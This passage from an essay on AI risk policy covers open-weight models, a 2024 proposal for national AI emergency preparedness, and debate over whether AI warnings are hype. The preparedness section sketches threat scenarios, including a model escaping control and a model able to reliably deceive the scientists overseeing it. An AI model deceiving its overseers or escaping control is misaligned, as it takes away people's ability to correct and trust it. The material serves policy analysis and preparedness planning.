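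Open-weight models also help defenders, who can use them to find flaws without sending private code to another company. This helps most when a software update can fix the flaw. Encryption built into cars, industrial equipment or satellites can take many years to replace, and a defender's AI does little to speed up the replacement.

### Preparing for an emergency

Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the federal government's national preparedness report did not mention AI. They proposed planning for AI as governments plan for terrorism and pandemics, without waiting for agreement on how likely a disaster is. They worked through three scenarios: a model escapes control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users bypass a released model's safeguards to make biological weapons.

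In the first scenario, a company's newest model speeds up AI research tenfold. Tests show that the model can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it, but so far it seems helpful. The company fears that a less careful rival will overtake it, so it starts using the model. Some employees are alarmed but don't know who in the government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously.

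Several of the paper's ten recommendations address that last problem. Officials would regularly interview employees at AI companies and staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Inspectors would work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants. A new unit would forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers, following written plans that state what would trigger a response. Regular drills would test the plans, as Eligible Receiver 97 tested the Pentagon's.

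The interviews, hotline and drills are cheap, and would be useful even if the scenario never happened. Resident inspectors are the most valuable proposal because they would answer to the government, unlike the auditors whom companies will hire under the Accord. They would also be the hardest to introduce, because companies would worry about their trade secrets and the government would have to compete with those companies for staff who understand the models.

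The paper also recommends that the government decide in advance which agency is responsible for what. In December 2026 the NSA and NIST gave the public different amounts of information about overlapping dangers, and a drill might have exposed that inconsistency earlier.

### Is the alarm overstated?

Some warnings about AI have already proved to be false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a primitive model by later standards, because people might use it to produce misleading text. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but it made the company's later warnings easier to dismiss.

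Some critics think the warnings serve those who make them. Calling a model dangerous also advertises its power, and strict rules can burden smaller rivals more than the companies that asked for them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Security specialists made a similar complaint about the lattice results, pointing out that useful quantum computers were still years away.

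The lattice papers are a weak example of hype, because Anthropic said they had no practical consequences for today's security and outsiders could inspect the mathematics. It is easier to suspect hype in the unpublished findings, because outsiders cannot check them and the government agencies that vouched for them have their own interests. But companies also have a strong motive to play dangers down, since a frightening test result can delay a profitable product, so motives are a poor guide to which warnings are true.

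Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more substantial objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, which leaves time to adapt, and that defenders can use AI too. They favour making society more resilient over restricting AI, because restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies. This is good advice for risks that remain uncertain. Replacing old encryption is one way to build resilience, but slow adoption is a problem when it delays defences like this.

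### Dates for AI

| Danger | Warning | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | February 2018: *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | October 2023: Executive Order 14110 | November 2023: the American and British institutes |
| Biological weapons | March 2023: OpenAI's account of GPT-4 | October 2023: the same order | November 2023: the same institutes |
| Agents outside their limits | June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | October 2023: the same order | November 2023: the same institutes |

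By these dates, governments took five years and nine months to respond to warnings about cyberattacks, eight months for biological weapons, and almost seven and a half years for agents. The same order and the same two institutes covered all three dangers, so the differences reflect when people gave the warnings more than how quickly officials dealt with each danger.

If only binding laws count as responses, the delays would end in August 2025, when the first duties on developers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act took effect. They would then be about seven and a half years, nearly two and a half years, and just over nine years. The delay for agents is the most open to dispute, because few systems in 2016 could act on their own outside games and laboratories. Developers began to build agents on models that could write and run code when GPT-4 was released in March 2023.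 Counting from then to November 2023, rather than to August 2025, would cut the delay to eight months.
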